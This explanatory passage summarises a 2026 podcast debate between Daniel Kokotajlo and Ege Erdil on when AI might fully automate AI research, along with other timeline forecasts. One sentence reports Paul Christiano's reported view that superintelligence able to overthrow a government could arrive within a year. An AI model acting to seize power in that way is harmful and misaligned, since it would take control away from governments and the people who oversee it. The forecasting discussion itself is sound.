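Even researchers who take explosive growth seriously disagree widely about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that a rapid feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at 10 to 20%.

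Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself through better software alone. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a great deal. That speedup would require AI systems to keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that they could do this for long enough to achieve a speedup such as ten years of progress in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

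Both hold views far from the typical economist's. Erdil was the more sceptical, but he had earlier concluded with Besiroglu that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought the chances were high enough that governments need a plan.

Others gave dates in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's account of Christiano's view that superintelligence able to overthrow the government has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year unless AI companies slow down. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. LEAP's median expert expects a much weaker kind of AI in 2050. People with striking views are more likely to appear on a podcast,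 so these forecasts don't show what most AI researchers think.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry about as fast as a person and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop.
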